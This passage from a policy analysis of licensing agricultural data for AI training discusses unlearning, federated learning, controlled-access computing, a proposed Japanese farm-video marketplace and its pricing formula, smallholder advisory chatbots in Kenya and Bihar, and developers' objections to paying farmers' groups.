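Other methods of machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data, are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several on language models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Methods meant to preserve the model's general usefulness left an average of 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in place, and 83 percent after routine compression. A licence that allows approximate unlearning instead of retraining should at least require an independent test of the result. If neither retraining nor testing is affordable, the practical remedy is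 a royalty that continues for as long as the model is in use.

### Training without handing over the records

In federated learning, members' records stay on the group's server instead of going to the developer. The developer sends its current model to the server, which trains it on the records and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The developer averages these with changes from other data holders, weighted by how much data each has, and sends out the updated model for another round.

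The group can count the training rounds, charge for them and stop taking part, but it cannot withdraw what the model has already learned. The model changes can also reveal something about individual records, so the developer may need to combine them under encryption or add random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Engineers also find it harder to correct errors in data they cannot see, which is a serious problem with yield monitor data.

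Controlled-access computing gives the group more power. The records stay on a computer run by the group or a trusted third party, and the developer sends in its code. The American dairy database already gives researchers access in this way. A key licence term is whether the trained model may leave. If it stays inside and only answers queries, the group can count every use and turn the model off when the licence ends. This is the closest the group can get to a reliable exit, but a developer would understandably be reluctant to leave its main product on someone else's computer. Special processors can run encrypted code that the machine's operator cannot read, and can certify which program ran. This protects both sides, although researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware.

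### Selling farm video

Researchers at Kyoto University of Advanced Science proposed a very different kind of sale in June 2026, a market for video to train farm robots. Under the design of Tanaka and Sato (2026), in *Conceptual Design of an Ecosystem for Real Farm Data Collection*, a device on the tractor films the work and uploads it automatically. Each device signs its files with a secret key, so the platform can reject footage from unknown devices or footage that someone has altered. An AI model labels what happens in each recording, and a formula sets the price:

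price = floor price × (1 + d + R)

Here d rises with recent purchases and falls when nobody buys. R measures rarity by adding −log p (the natural logarithm) for each scene, where p is the share of all the footage made up of that type of scene. With a floor of 1,000 yen, a new recording with one scene of a type that makes up 1 percent of the footage costs 5,600 yen.

The platform would split the farmers' share of the revenue equally among everyone who uploaded at least one recording in the period. Suppose it sells 10,000 recordings at 5,600 yen, passes on half the money and has 10,000 active farmers. Each farmer gets 2,800 yen, whether they filmed a wild boar or an empty field. This is simple and treats farmers alike, but it rewards uploading one dull clip and then stopping. The price formula also has a weakness, because it puts a higher price on rare scenes even when they are less useful.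 Ten scenes of something odd would cost far more than one clear recording of ordinary weeding, though the weeding may be the most useful for training a robot.

Tanaka and Sato have not built or simulated the system. To show that companies could afford the data, they estimate that farm robots could be worth up to 4.3 trillion yen a year in Japan, roughly half of which is the value of replacing farm labour, including farmers' own income. They then suppose that robot companies earn 1 percent of the total, about 43 billion yen. Even if those companies spent all of it on data, it would come to about 50,000 yen for each of Japan's 867,000 farms. They call it exploitation to collect such data without payment, and argue that a price would give farmers the power to refuse. Their marketplace, however, would give farmers some income but very little oversight, because it has no step at which a farmer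 approves a buyer and they don't specify what buyers may do with the video afterwards.

### Smallholders who ask a chatbot

Most of the world's farms are smaller than 2 hectares, and few have a combine that logs yield. Smallholders increasingly supply data through the questions they ask advisory services. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In its example, a bean grower in Kenya phones to ask in Swahili when to plant. Software turns her speech into text and translates it into English. A language model combines the question with a weather forecast and planting advice from a library of documents, and she hears a spoken answer in Swahili 5 to 8 seconds later.

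A developer could reuse that call to improve speech recognition in a language with few recordings, or to learn which pests are spreading and which inputs people will soon want to buy. FarmerChat, one of the five, has more than a million users across several countries (Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*). The grower has little power to hold anything back, because Kenya has fewer than one public adviser per thousand farmers and refusing may mean getting no advice.

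CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres, is working on these services through its food policy institute, IFPRI. IFPRI's *Beyond the algorithm* warns that firms use restrictive terms to claim proprietary rights over farm data, often in countries with weak consent laws, and calls for farmers to help design the tools. IFPRI's *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter* adds that farmers should be able to question these systems and seek changes. CABI, a partner in the same project, lists farmers' lack of bargaining power among the dangers in its *Risk and Ethics Assessment and the GAIA Ethics Toolkit* (2025).

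The project offers ethical guidance to the people who ask the chatbots questions, but its most concrete tools protect the organisations whose documents feed the chatbots. CABI is developing a model licence for publishers and universities, and Haynes wrote his price guide for the same readers. IFPRI's *GAIA2 Data Management and Access Plan* (2026), a template, covers how an organisation licenses and monitors its own agricultural content, and suggests leaving personal data out.

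Several clauses from the growers' licence would also suit callers. The service could ask callers, in their own language, for permission to train on their questions, separately from permission to answer them, and keep answering those who refuse. A farmers' association could hold the licence and receive the reports. Cash matters less, because if a developer paid $1 million for questions from a million farmers, each farmer would get a dollar. The association would do better to ask for a guaranteed free service and speech models that local developers can also use.

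### What developers object to

Developers' first objection is cost. Jauhar, in *AI, copyright, and content licensing in digital agriculture*, accepts that negotiating licences takes time and money, but argues that standard contracts reduce the burden and that lawsuits cost more. The lawsuit argument works for books but hardly at all for yield maps, because farmers have little to sue over. A developer that already has enough records under its old terms can rationally decline to pay, so the group would have to offer something new, such as better-cleaned data or records from unusual soils. High prices could also hurt small developers most. Haynes suggests charging them less than large companies, and a growers' group could do the same.

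Developers also argue that nobody can trace how much a given record contributed to a model. This is true of single farms, and even STIM, which requires attribution software, keeps a fallback for cases where the software is unreliable. But the buyer only has to value the group's records as a whole. It can train the yield model once with them and once without, then compare the errors on fields that neither version has seen. The group can divide the payment by acreage. The two sides may still dispute the test's result, because it depends on whose records are already in the model, as the price table shows.

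The objection about speed is more serious. A group board that meets four times a year could hold up a developer that updates its product every week, and a rival with no such contract would pull ahead. Training on locked servers also slows engineers down. The conflict is smaller for a yield model, because the harvest ends in November and growers need next year's recommendations by spring. The group could approve a list of purposes in advance and allow itself ten working days to object to anything new. That schedule would not suit a general-purpose model trained continually on new data, and its developer would probably rather do without the group's records than accept the delay.
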